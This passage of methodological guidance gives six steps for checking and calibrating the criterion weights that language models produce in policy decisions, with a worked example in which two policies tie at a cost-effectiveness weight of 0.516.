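1. State the ranges. Write down the worst and best level of each criterion before scoring the options, and include them in every prompt about weights. Searches found no test of how well models adjust their weights to these levels.
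2. Vary the hierarchy. Ask for weights with each criterion whole, then with it split into parts, and then in stages. Nobody appears to have tested splitting directly on weights from models.
3. Reverse the anchors. Ask from a low starting number and from a high one in separate conversations. Researchers have measured anchoring in models on estimation questions, but not whether this remedy improves their weights.
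4. Score the criteria separately, with one option in each prompt. Tests on models by Sunkavalli and by Xie and Alanwar support this step.
5. Calibrate on cases that people have scored, criterion by criterion. This reduced errors in Sunkavalli's tests on essays, but there is no comparable test on policy scores.
6. Report the options that win under all permissible weights. When Pan and colleagues stated this rule in the prompt, models with reasoning turned on followed it almost perfectly. A spreadsheet can also apply it without a model.

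No study described here tests all six steps together. Testing the weighting takes little effort, since three versions of the hierarchy and two anchors, with 20 repetitions of each combination, require only 120 conversations. Calibration takes much more effort because it needs people.

Suppose these checks give weights on cost-effectiveness between 0.45 and 0.58. In the original example, B wins by 4.1 points at 0.45, and A wins by 4.0 at 0.58. The department should then report that either policy could win and that they tie at a weight of 0.516, and leave the choice to someone accountable. If B's fairness score were 50, A would win by at least 8 points at every weight in the range.

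The spread of a model's answers shows only how much they vary. All 120 answers could give fairness too little weight, which would put the right weight outside their range. The people whose priorities should count therefore have to set the permissible weights, ideally before they see the model's. When the supplier changes the model, the department should repeat every step that uses it.
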